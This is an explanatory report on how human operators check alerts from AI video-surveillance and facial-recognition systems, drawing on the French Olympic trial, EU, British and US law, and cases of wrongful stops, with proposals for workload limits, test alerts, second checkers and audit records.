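A limit is useful only if somebody has to act when alerts exceed it. Managers could add staff, remove cameras, stop looking for less important events, or raise the alert threshold and accept more missed events. The worst choice would be to let alerts pile up, because which ones went unread would then depend on chance.

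### Repeats, pauses and deadlines

With RATP's minimum gap of 30 seconds between alerts, a cleaner working in a closed area for 20 minutes could trigger 40 alerts. A longer gap would reduce the number but might hide a trespasser who arrived after the cleaner. The software could instead group the repeats into one entry with a count and the latest picture, and move the entry back to the top of the list if a second person appeared. This would still miss a trespasser who arrived just as the cleaner left, because the French software couldn't tell one person from another.

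French operators also could not pause the analysis on a camera themselves. The Comité d'évaluation thought they should have been able to pause it on one or more cameras for a set time, without asking an administrator. It also suggested limiting the hours of analysis, for instance by switching it off at night when no operator is there to check alerts.

Pausing alerts has its own risks, since an operator might forget about the pause or use it to avoid work. A pause would be safer if it covered only one type of event in one zone, ended automatically and stayed visible on the screen. The system should record who started it and why. Pausing alerts for a railway track might also need a supervisor's approval, because a missed event there could be fatal.

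An alert's priority should depend on how much harm the event could do and how soon, as well as on the alert's score. SNCF has 20 minutes to investigate an abandoned object, so an alert about a bag can usually wait while an operator checks one about a person on the track. The track alert may deserve attention first even if its score is lower.

Managers can set the time allowed for checking an alert by working backwards from when the harm would happen. If the next train is four minutes away and stopping it takes two, the operator has less than two minutes, including any time the alert spends in the queue. An unanswered alert could go to a second person after one minute.

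A deadline also requires someone who can respond. The committee reports that RATP halved the time between an alert and an intervention, and cites it as an example of an organisation with enough staff to act on alerts.

### Dismissing alerts and passing them on

An operator who dismisses an alert should choose a reason from a short list, such as "harmless object", "authorised person", "nothing there" and "couldn't tell". Fifty dismissals for authorised people might lead a manager to change the hours when the AI analyses video, while repeated reports of puddles might lead an engineer to adjust the camera. "Couldn't tell" should not count as a false alert, because the operator may have opened the camera too late to see a real event.

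If choosing a reason for each alert takes five seconds, it adds five minutes to a shift with 60 alerts. At the Cannes festival, it would have added almost four hours a day. This is a good reason to reduce the number of alerts before asking operators to keep better records.

RATP had a fairly clear procedure for the doubtful cases that its operators checked in pairs. They consulted the security control room, and staff then opened an alarm form and, if necessary, sent a station employee or a security team, depending on the qualifications needed. Other control rooms could copy this procedure. For gun alerts, they should also require everyone who received the alert to confirm that they have seen any cancellation, which might have prevented the confrontation at Kenwood High School.

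RATP also kept a fault book at the workstation. Its technical team analysed each fault, sometimes with the supplier, Wintics, and passed on a summary at each round of adjustments. This can improve the software, but operators also need to know whether their own decisions were right. An operator who sends a team to a suspected intrusion should hear what the team found, even if it is the next day.

Training in the French trial ranged from about an hour at RATP to a full day before each event in Cannes. SNCF gave its staff three two-hour sessions, on the software, on data protection and security, and on ethics. It added the ethics session on its own initiative. The suppliers trained some staff, who then taught their colleagues.

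Despite a day of training in Cannes, the film festival had the worst results in the trial. Training could not have given one officer enough time to check 20 alerts every ten minutes. Longer training may still be worthwhile if operators spend it learning how particular cameras fail. The draft standard recommends shadowing experienced colleagues to learn about trouble spots, gaps in coverage and likely sources of error.

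### Testing the human check

Real incidents are too rare to show how well an operator checks alerts. Marois and colleagues cite a finding that an operator in a local police station might encounter one critical incident every four days. Test alerts can provide more practice. A manager mixes alerts with known answers into the ordinary ones and counts how many the operator judges correctly. Some should show real events and others convincing mistakes by the software, because otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by accepting everything.

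Airports already do something similar by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. In surveillance, Donald's thesis examined inserting objects into video to keep operators alert. Those operators were searching video rather than checking alerts, so the results can't show how well test alerts would work for verification.

Test alerts also raise the share of alerts that need a response. If one in 100 alerts is real and a manager adds four test alerts to every 100, about one in 21 needs a response. Operators might then check more carefully, since people in experiments respond more when alerts are more often correct. They might also learn to recognise the tests, for example by noticing that the train in the recorded video isn't the one due at the platform.

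Someone who handles 18 of 20 test events correctly could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 68% to 99%, so managers should be wary of ranking individuals by their scores. The draft standard also warns that individual targets can harm teamwork, especially when pay depends on them. The system must stop a test alert before anybody sends a team. Tests involving guns would be safer in a separate training session.

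Another approach is to have a reviewer check a random sample of dismissed alerts. If 1% of dismissals are wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 has a 37% chance of finding no mistakes. Finding none in 300 would be fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Checking 300 takes five hours at a minute each. The reviewer could also check very quick dismissals of serious alerts, but should keep these separate from the random sample when estimating the error rate.

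Sampling is a standard quality-control method from other industries. The French trial's few checks for missed events tested the software, not the operator. RATP kept the trial's video for only 24 hours, so a reviewer would have had to check dismissed alerts daily or save clips of them.

An organisation could also ask operators for a first judgement before showing them the software's claim. They would watch the clip, record what they noticed and only then read "abandoned object". For face recognition, the officer would compare the two images before learning whether the software had matched them. But if every pair came from an alert, the officer would already know that the software had matched it, so the system would have to mix in pairs that the software had rejected.

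The earlier experiments on face matching and drone alerts give only limited support for having people answer before they see the software's advice, since many abandoned a correct first answer after seeing the advice. Neither experiment compared them with people who gave no first answer, so answering first may still have helped. Recording the first answer would at least let a manager count how often the software's advice changed a correct judgement into a wrong one.

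The delay makes this approach unsuitable for urgent alerts, and hiding the type of event would force operators to search the whole image. The approach is probably more useful for training, reviewing dismissed alerts, or a second checker with time to look properly.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two people check each alert, and both must accept it before anyone acts. If each wrongly accepts 10% of false alerts and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 10% of 10%, or 1%, of false alerts.

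Now suppose that the second person copies the first person's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise. When the first person wrongly accepts an alert, the chance that the second does too is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1), or 55%. Together they accept 10% × 55%, or 5.5%, of false alerts. The second person prevents half as many mistakes as they would if they always judged independently.

Requiring two people to agree also means losing more real alerts. The table also assumes that each person wrongly dismisses 10% of real alerts.

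| Procedure | False alerts accepted | Real alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 10% |
| Both must accept, independent | 1% | 19% |
| Both must accept, second follows the first half the time | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| Either can accept, independent | 19% | 1% |

It makes sense to require two reviewers to agree before police stop someone because of a face match. For a person on a railway track, it would be better to let either reviewer raise the alarm. The same organisation might reasonably use both rules.

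The choice also affects the second checker's workload. If both checkers must accept an alert, then out of 1,000 false alerts the second reviews only the 100 that the first accepted. If either can accept it, the second reviews the 900 that the first dismissed, which is probably practical only for a few serious types of alert.

The system should hide the first person's decision so that the second person judges independently. It should also send the second person some alerts that the first dismissed, because otherwise receiving an alert would reveal that the first person had not dismissed it. Even then, the same lookalike can fool both people. In RATP's pairs, operators asked for a second opinion only when in doubt, so nobody questioned a mistake that the first operator felt sure about.

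### Staff, delay and stored data

Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five people working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Cannes used nine officers to keep one on duty throughout the festival. Only municipal police officers could use the software there, so the town had to take them off the streets. It wanted permission to use its civilian video staff instead. The Paris police also found it hard to spare someone just for alerts during busy events. A second post would double the staff needed, although a supervisor already on duty could check a small number of accepted alerts.

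A second check also takes time. In 30 seconds, a person walking normally covers about 40 metres, so officers may lose someone in a crowd while two colleagues compare faces. Gun alerts leave even less time. The second checker therefore needs to be available immediately.

Recording test results, reasons for dismissal and clips creates more data about the public and the staff. An organisation can reduce this by saving clips only for the sample it intends to review and deleting them afterwards. It could keep error counts for longer, without the pictures or the operators' names. Investigators may need the full record of a serious incident, so the deletion rules should exempt disputed alerts.

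A control room that can make only one of these changes at first should probably cut the number of alerts. The evidence that workload affects checking is better than the evidence for the other measures, and fewer alerts would also leave operators more time for those measures.

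## What does the law require of the human check?

Laws in the EU, Britain and parts of the United States often require a person to make the decision after a face match, but they seldom specify what that person must be able to see. None of the main rules explicitly requires an organisation to show its operators what a detection was based on. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because suppliers will have to design facial recognition so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output. That duty mostly doesn't cover alerts about intruders, bags or guns, and French law limits what such alerts may contain.

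### Which systems are high-risk under the AI Act

Most of the Act's rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, and Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces part of that list. One entry is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from features such as their faces without their active involvement, usually at a distance. Live facial recognition fits this description whether a police force or a supermarket uses it.

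According to the European Commission, most event detection isn't on the list of high-risk systems. The Commission's *Biometrics* page gives examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk, and its *Law Enforcement* page adds more.

| What the software does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compares faces from stadium cameras with a database after an incident | Yes | It identifies people who take no active part |
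| Looks for banned fans as people step up to a camera to enter a stadium | No | The fans take an active part |
| Detects trespassers on railway tracks with thermal cameras | No | It detects people without identifying them |
| Detects weapons or suspicious parcels | No | It looks for objects |
| Detects running, raised arms or a fighting stance | No | It doesn't identify anyone |
| Follows a suspect by clothing colour and body outline | No | It uses no biometric features |
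| Judges the mood of a concert crowd from faces, voices and movements | Yes | It recognises emotions |

The railway example involves thermal cameras, but the Commission's main reason would also apply to SNCF's ordinary cameras, since they too detected somebody on the track without identifying them. A shop probably couldn't use the stadium-entrance exception if it simply filmed customers as they walked in.

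The distinction is much finer for behaviour. Software that flags a fighting stance is not high-risk in these examples, but a police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" from a person's gait, movements and face is, because the Commission treats this as inferring anger. Two suppliers could sell nearly the same alert and face different rules because they described it differently.

The classification therefore depends on what the software does with people's identities, characteristics or emotions, and much less on the consequences of a mistake. The false gun alert at Kenwood High School brought armed police to a boy with a crisp packet, yet similar software would probably fall outside the Act's oversight duties. The case for leaving gun detectors off the list is weak, because a false alert can put someone's life at risk and the human check is the main protection against it. The case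 is reasonable for object detectors in general, since most are simple tools and the duties are expensive to meet.

These examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) from EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter on the Act.

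### What the Act requires for facial recognition

Article 13 requires the supplier to design the system so that the organisation using it can interpret its output. The supplier must also provide instructions covering the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any information the system can give to explain its output. A police force could receive these instructions without any of them reaching the officer in the van.

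Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, which gives suppliers some leeway. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

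Together, these articles probably entitle an officer to see both faces, since nobody could interpret a match correctly from a name alone. It is less clear that they require a supplier to show the score or the threshold. A supplier could argue that officers need only know how often the system is wrong, and could cite Mueller and colleagues' experiment, in which people were no more accurate with a score than with a simple verdict. The reason a person is on the watchlist may not count as the software's output.

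The duty about automation bias may achieve little by itself, since knowing the error rate didn't stop students in the chemical-plant experiments from accepting alarms unchecked. A supplier could put a warning about automation bias on every screen without making officers any better at spotting a lookalike.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73, which explains this rule (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The rule doesn't prevent the second person from seeing the first one's answer.

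EU or national law can exempt systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person rule if legislators consider it disproportionate. One police officer could then confirm a match before a stop that ended in an arrest, while a supermarket would still need two people to confirm a match before asking a customer to leave. The need for speed is a decent argument for the exemption in a street operation, but not in a search of stored footage, where a few minutes seldom matter.

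Other parts of the Act ban police from using real-time facial recognition in public places except for certain purposes, such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes, and require authorisation for those uses. Even then, police cannot take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone. The same limit applies to searches of recorded footage.

An inspector could easily confirm that two people had approved a match, because the system has to log who verified it, but checking whether their oversight works is harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist would find a missing second name but would not detect a pair of officers who approve every match. Article 14 says oversight should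 aim to prevent or reduce risks, which is a good reason for inspectors to include some known false matches in their tests.

### When the duties start

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't apply yet. In July 2026 an EU amendment to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, moved the start date for Annex III systems, including facial recognition, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The new date for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, is 2 August 2028. The ban on most real-time police facial recognition has applied since February 2025.

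Systems already on the market when the duties start have more time. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. For other existing systems, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly. A shop that installed facial recognition in 2027 could therefore use it for years without having two people confirm each match, as long as the design didn't change significantly. Data protection law would still apply.

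### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for explicit consent, some contracts and decisions that a law authorises with safeguards. Police work comes under a separate directive. Its Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects on people or significantly affect them, unless a law allows such decisions and guarantees at least the right to human intervention.

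Most event alerts don't raise this issue. For example, sending a guard to look at a suitcase decides nothing about its owner. But arresting someone clearly has a legal effect, and throwing a customer out of the only supermarket in town might be significant enough to count. In such cases, it matters whether a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a person pressed the button.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender had turned her down. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan. Otherwise the agency could avoid Article 22 because it hadn't refused the loan itself, and the lender might be unable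 to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The same reasoning could apply to a face alert. Suppose a security company runs the software, and shop managers eject nearly everyone the software flags. The managers make the final decision, but they draw strongly on the alert, so a court might treat the alert as the decision. The company would then have to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22.

There are some good objections to extending the ruling this far. A low credit score led to a refusal in almost every case, and the bank had no simple way of checking it. A manager, by contrast, can compare two faces, and a police officer can also ask for a name. The case also concerned the GDPR, so it doesn't directly settle how the police directive applies. The ruling seems most relevant where staff are told only to remove a customer and can't examine the match.

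European data protection authorities say in their guidance on Article 22 that organisations can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. On this reading, a cursory check doesn't avoid the rule, because an operator who accepts every alert in two seconds has no real influence on the outcome.

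Proving that a check was cursory is harder. In the Western Australian trial, an officer who checked perfectly would have accepted 97% of the alerts, and one who never looked would have accepted 100%. Over a shift with ten alerts, the two officers' records would often be identical. A regulator would need to know how long officers spent on each alert, what they could see, and how they handled alerts known to be false.

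These rules don't require an organisation to show operators the detection basis, but hiding it weakens the claim that the human check is meaningful. It would be hard to argue that an operator who saw only a camera number and the words "wanted person" had considered all the relevant data. The law is more explicit about explaining automated decisions to the people they affect. The GDPR gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, and the AI Act will give them a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. A person wrongly stopped could therefore have a clearer legal claim to an explanation than the officer who had to check the alert.

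### French law and the content of an alert

Under Article 10 of the French law of 19 May 2023, the software used for the Olympic trial could only draw an operator's attention to events it was programmed to detect. Its alerts could not by themselves justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. Riotton (2025) sets out these conditions in *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux de Mme Véronique Riotton*, a parliamentary report on a later bill.

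The last condition requires a human decision but sets no level of care for it. The condition about "no other result" could even hinder the operator. On a strict reading, the software may not display an outline around a suitcase or a score of 0.7, because each is an additional result. On a looser reading, the outline is part of indicating the event, because it shows where the event is. The looser reading seems better for an outline, which adds nothing to what the ordinary video shows. A score is harder to defend, because it is new information from the software.

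A decree also required organisations to train and authorise the staff who received alerts. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected all the organisations in the trial. According to Riotton, it checked what they were detecting, the conditions of use, who had access and how they informed the public. None of these checks would have revealed an operator who routinely dismissed alerts without looking.

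Outside the trial, a human check could not make the analysis lawful. Nice used software that continuously analysed street video for cars parked illegally outside schools and alerted the police. The CNIL inspected the software in April 2023 and later found that it broke the law, so the city took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Nice argued that French law already allowed the cameras and that the software wasn't high-risk under the AI Act. Clubic (2026) reports that the court ruled against the city on 30 January 2026. The judges held that the security code authorises cameras but doesn't mention algorithms that analyse all their footage, and that such analysis would need a specific law.

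The ruling shows that a system that is not high-risk under the AI Act may avoid the Act's oversight duties and still be illegal under national law. The objection in Nice was to the software analysing everyone in the street, which it did before any officer saw an alert, rather than to how officers checked the alerts.

Parliament has repeatedly voted to extend the Olympic trial. In 2025 it voted for an extension to March 2027, but the Constitutional Council struck out the provision because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill. A law on the 2030 Winter Olympics then extended the trial to the end of 2027. The Ripost law of 18 August 2026, a wide-ranging public order law, extends it again to 31 December 2030.

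Ripost also allows the software beyond sports, leisure and cultural events. The government's explanation in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n°907* (2026) gives an international summit and a tourist site as examples of what the wider rules could cover. According to Başhoruz's *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (2026), the transport minister has mentioned the Gare du Nord, airports and Marseille's Saint-Charles station. Clubic (2026) reports that the interior minister must publish the list of permanently or exceptionally exposed sites, and that lawyers were still waiting for it in early October.

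The text that the Sénat adopted in July would have allowed analysis at sites under permanent threat for as long as the cameras were authorised, which in France can be five years. The Constitutional Council limited this to three months at a time. Clubic explains that the limit applies to each authorisation and that authorities can renew it, although La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* describes the limit as though it applied to the whole extension.

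The campaign group La Quadrature du Net argues in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that unlimited renewals could make the surveillance almost permanent. This is a fair concern, although officials will have to justify each renewal, and the law requires them to suspend an authorisation once its conditions no longer hold. The end of each three-month period would be a good time to review how operators had handled the alerts, but Ripost's changes do not require this. The changes concern where, why and for how long organisations may use the software, and leave the limits on the content of an alert as they were.

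French shops still have no equivalent law. Some use software that looks for gestures associated with theft. La Quadrature says the Conseil d'État and the CNIL consider this software illegal. One amendment published by the Assemblée nationale would have copied Article 10's limits on alerts into a bill to legalise such software, and another would have required shops to record what they did after each alert. Supporters of the bill then tried to add its contents to Ripost, but a joint committee of the two chambers removed those provisions.

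### Britain after Bridges

The leading British case began when South Wales Police scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, in Cardiff. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful. Officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was also inadequate, and it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

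The force had pointed out that staff always checked a match before acting on it. The judges didn't accept that this answered the question about bias, partly because people also make mistakes in identifying faces, which agrees with the face-matching experiments. Their decision means that a British force can't rely on its officers to make up for software it hasn't examined.

Trade secrecy did not excuse the force either. The manufacturer had refused to give details of the data used to train the software, which the court thought might be understandable, but the police still had their own duty to investigate possible bias. A police force can apply this reasoning when buying software by refusing any contract that doesn't give it enough information to test for bias. The ruling doesn't entitle the individual officer to see a score or an explanation.

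Britain has also rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and a parallel rule applies to the police. This covers cursory checks more directly than the EU text does, since clicking to approve an alert without reviewing it isn't meaningful involvement. The Act still doesn't specify how much an officer has to see or do. Comparing two clear photographs and asking the person's name would surely be enough, but approving a name on a phone without a picture probably wouldn't.

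No British statute specifically covers live facial recognition. Police rely on their general powers, together with human rights, equality and data protection law and the policies they wrote after Bridges. The Home Office consulted on a dedicated legal framework from December 2025 to February 2026. In April, the High Court rejected Shaun Thompson's challenge, which makes new legislation less urgent for the police because they can continue under the existing rules unless he wins on appeal.

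For now, showing officers both images is a matter of policy and guidance. The College of Policing's guidance on what officers should consider is more detailed than these statutes. A new law could make that guidance a legal minimum, for example by requiring forces to show the officer both images and the reason for the watchlist entry.

### Evidence before arrest in the United States

American rules on face matches come mainly from states, cities and court settlements, and no general federal law requires police to verify a match before an arrest. The Federal Trade Commission's settlement with Rite Aid bound only that company. Many of the local rules require evidence other than the match, whereas Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires a second person to look at the match.

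Washington State's law has both kinds of rule. Police can't use a facial recognition result as the only basis for probable cause, the standard for an arrest. If a public agency uses facial recognition to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, a trained person with the authority to change the decision must review it. Training must cover the system's limits and how to interpret its output. These review requirements are fairly close to Article 14's, and they also don't specify what should be on the screen. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, likewise requires police to support a match with independently obtained evidence.

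Detroit has tighter rules because police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a facial recognition search. In a 2024 settlement of his lawsuit, the city agreed that police would not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result. They also can't put a person in a photo line-up because of such a result unless they first have independent evidence linking the person to the crime.

The rule on line-ups addresses the easy mistake of counting one resemblance as two pieces of evidence. The software picks a man because he looks like the thief, and when the police show his photograph to a witness, the witness may pick him for the same reason. A phone record or a receipt that places him near the shop would be better evidence because it doesn't depend on his face. Requiring such independent evidence probably protects better against mistaking a lookalike for the thief than asking a second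 officer to compare the pictures.

A limit on arrests works better for investigations than for live alerts. Detectives with a recorded image can spend a week looking for other evidence, while an officer watching a suspect walk away can't. The limit also doesn't prevent a frightening stop. Washington deals with this partly by allowing most real-time use only with a warrant or in an emergency.

The closest thing to a legal rule on checking a live alert comes from a licence-plate case. In 2009 a plate reader in San Francisco misread one digit on Denise Green's car and matched it to a stolen vehicle. The picture was blurred, and the officers who received the alert radioed it on without confirming the plate by eye. Another officer assumed they had checked it. Police stopped Green at gunpoint and handcuffed her, although she was driving a Lexus car and the plate they wanted belonged to a GMC truck.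 A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unreasonable.

An officer could have discovered the mistake by reading the plate or looking at the car, so the case gives police a strong reason to check whatever they can see before a stop. But it doesn't require a supplier to show them more. The state laws and the Detroit settlement cover facial recognition, not gun alerts. At Kenwood, the police would have had to rely on general limits on stops and searches, and on the school's own procedure for cancelling an alert.

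## Who answers for a wrong decision?

In the SNCF tunnel case, the official offence report named the operator who saw the trespasser but not the algorithm that had sent the alert. The Comité d'évaluation accepted this because a human had made the detection. No other SNCF or RATP alert led to an offence report.

The omission probably did this trespasser little harm, since a person is either in a closed tunnel or not. It would matter more if the operator had only glimpsed someone near the entrance. The defence would then want the court to know that the operator had opened the camera expecting an intruder. In the face-matching experiments, people accepted a weaker resemblance as a match after reading "same person", and an alert about a forbidden zone might influence a witness similarly.

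A defendant who doesn't know about the alert also can't ask whether the software was legal. If a town ran the software without legal authority, as Nice did outside its schools, an offence report that omitted the alert would read as though an officer had happened to be watching that camera. A court might accept the video as evidence even if the defendant objected, but it could hardly consider an objection that nobody knew to raise.

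Discrimination would be harder to detect too. The committee gives the example of an organisation that uses the software on only one stand of a stadium to target younger or poorer spectators. The committee found no discriminatory use in the trial. A lawyer who suspected discrimination elsewhere would need to know which prosecutions had begun with an alert. A sentence in each offence report giving the time and type of any alert would provide that information.

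### Who knew what, and who could change it

A wrong decision often has several causes, and the people behind them know different things.

| Who | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the training footage lacked and how the software failed in tests | The model, the display and the warnings to buyers |
| Installer | Where the zones and thresholds were, and the conditions during setup | The zones, the thresholds and the choice of camera |
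| Organisation | The number of alerts, the staffing and the recurring faults | The staffing, the procedures and whether to use the software at all |
| Operator | What the screen showed, and anything they knew about the place | Whether to accept the alert, dismiss it or ask for help |
| Officer | What the operator passed on, and what the person says or carries | Whether to stop the person, and how |

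Suppose a maintenance worker bumps a camera, and the zone drawn over a railway track now covers part of the platform. The Comité d'évaluation warns that a moved camera produces many false alerts and missed events. An operator would see passengers reported as trespassers and might dismiss the next alert too quickly. That would be the operator's mistake, but SNCF's operators couldn't redraw the zone. The organisation could have checked the camera's position after the maintenance, and the developer could have made the software warn users when the view changed.

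Some wrong decisions result from reasonable choices by people who never handle an alert. Organisations often mount cameras high up to protect them from theft and damage, but the software detects less well from there. A camera connected over a 4G network may send too few images per second for the detector to work properly. An operator who misses an event for either reason may not know the problem exists.

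The last officer to handle an alert is usually the one best able to find out about the person involved, despite knowing the least about the software. In the San Francisco licence-plate case, an officer assumed that colleagues had already checked the plate. Anyone who handles an alert can make the same assumption about the person before them, so a procedure should specify who checks what.

### Blaming the nearest person

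Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. The automated system received the water level in the steam generator tank, but the control room had no direct indicator of it. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. News reports mostly blamed human error. SNCF's operators had a similar disadvantage, though with much less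 at stake, because they never saw the outlines the software had drawn.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Even so, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

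Her idea doesn't imply that the operator is always innocent. *What's my role?* (2024) finds the driver in the Uber case blameworthy for not watching the road closely enough and intervening too late. It also finds that Uber failed to monitor the driver's attention because the company underestimated how much people relax when they trust an automated system. An earlier warning from the car would have given the driver more time. Both the driver and the company could therefore deserve blame, for different failures.

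The way people measure a system can also push blame towards its users. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) repeats Elish's argument about Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards used to certify it, so only the pilots seemed to have failed. Facewatch's advertised accuracy figure could have the same effect. If a manager approaches the wrong customer after a correct alert, the figure stays the same and the mistake looks like the manager's alone.

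According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), the nearest operator is often blamed because their failure to intervene is easy to see, and sued because they are often the easiest person to sue. The point about lawsuits may apply less to surveillance, because many legal systems make employers liable for mistakes that employees make at work. A wrongly accused shopper would normally sue the shop, while the employee is more likely to face discipline or public criticism. Regulators can also act against the company rather than its staff, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Rite Aid.

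*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) tries to quantify how much an operator contributes, using a simulated fault in a control room. The alarm was so much better than the operator at detecting the fault that the best policy was always to follow it. The operator's decision then added nothing to the alarm's, so the operator's causal responsibility in the model was zero. It would also be zero if a strict procedure required the operator to obey every alarm.

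By this measure, a shop worker with orders to remove everyone the software flags has no causal responsibility for a wrong removal. The measure is less helpful for deciding blame, because a police officer who can compare two clear photographs but never does so also adds nothing to the alert, yet deserves criticism for it.

### Is the human check a safeguard or an excuse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that requiring a human check can make things worse. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, but the policies still make flawed systems seem acceptable because an agency can promise that a person will catch the mistakes. When that person fails, blame shifts to frontline staff and away from the officials who chose the system and the company that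 sold it.

He proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would have exposed a gap in the French trial, where no organisation reported how well its operators checked alerts. A small town might struggle to test its oversight, but a supplier or national agency could run the test once for each product and display.

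The best reply to Green is that a weak check can still prevent harm. Officers in the Metropolitan Police's early trials and supermarket staff in New Zealand rejected many alerts. Some of those rejections may have been wrong, but without a check, the officers and staff would have approached everyone the software flagged.

People can also use discretion where a rule fits badly. For example, someone sitting on a station floor beside three bags may trigger an abandoned-object alert. An operator can see whether the person needs help, and that sending a security team would be unkind.

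A human check also gives the person affected someone to challenge. A lawyer can ask SNCF's operator what was on the screen, and the operator can admit to having been unsure. In Mito, Japan, by contrast, loudspeakers are to issue a warning when software detects someone on camera touting for bars, apparently without anyone checking first, according to The Japan News' *AI Cameras Detect Passersby Being Lured in Mito Entertainment District* (2026). If the software mistakes a man greeting a friend for a tout, there is no operator on the spot to correct the warning or take the blame for it.

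Green doesn't want agencies simply to abandon human oversight, and some defenders of oversight share his dislike of token checks. When the British government proposed removing Article 22, the rule on automated decisions, Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* argued that the rule should instead require genuine oversight and ban decisions in which an official rubber-stamps a computer's score.

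The evidence on operators supports each side in different conditions. The safety team at Kenwood High School had a clear picture and rejected a false gun alert. The lone officer at the Cannes film festival had too little time and no outline showing what had triggered each alert. The drone experiment showed that explanations don't necessarily help. The Comité d'évaluation reports that France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseure des droits, also questioned how much freedom operators really have once an alert arrives.

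It is fair to blame an operator who accepts an alert without looking, despite having a clear picture, enough time and the authority to dismiss it. Blaming the officer in Cannes for one mistake among thousands of alerts would be unfair, because the town decided how many the officer received. In cases between these two, a fair judgement depends on details that an investigator can find only if somebody recorded them.

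### What a record has to contain

Suppose an operator closes an intrusion alert after two seconds and a train then hits someone. If the log contains only the operator's name and the time, the operator looks careless. A fuller record might show that the alert gave only a camera name, that the picture took 40 seconds to load and that 14 other alerts were waiting.

| What to record | What an investigator could learn |
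|---|---|
| Video clip, including the seconds before the alert | Whether the event happened or the person was there |
| Score, threshold, zone and rule | Whether the alert was borderline or a setting was wrong |
| Software version | Whether the same version made this mistake elsewhere |
| Everything the operator's screen displayed | Whether the operator could have noticed the mistake |
| Times when the alert arrived, the operator opened it and the operator decided | Whether the operator had time to look, and did |
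| Number of other alerts waiting | Whether the workload was reasonable |
| Decision and reason | What the operator believed |
| Who else received the alert, and any cancellation | Where communication failed |

For identity alerts, the record also needs the watchlist image and the reason for the entry as they were at the time of the alert, because somebody may correct the list later. The screen display is probably the easiest item to forget, since software can log a score without logging whether anybody saw it. In the East Dulwich case, a record of what the overhead monitor showed might explain the red ring that Matt Arnold says he saw around his face.

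Investigators also need a record they can trust. The Comité d'évaluation says nothing in French law prevents a prosecution that begins with an alert, but it stresses the need to protect the evidence from alteration and put it under digital seal. A common way to detect tampering is to calculate a short code from each record and include it in the next one. If someone later changes a record, its code no longer matches the stored one. This check can't establish whether the original entry was true.

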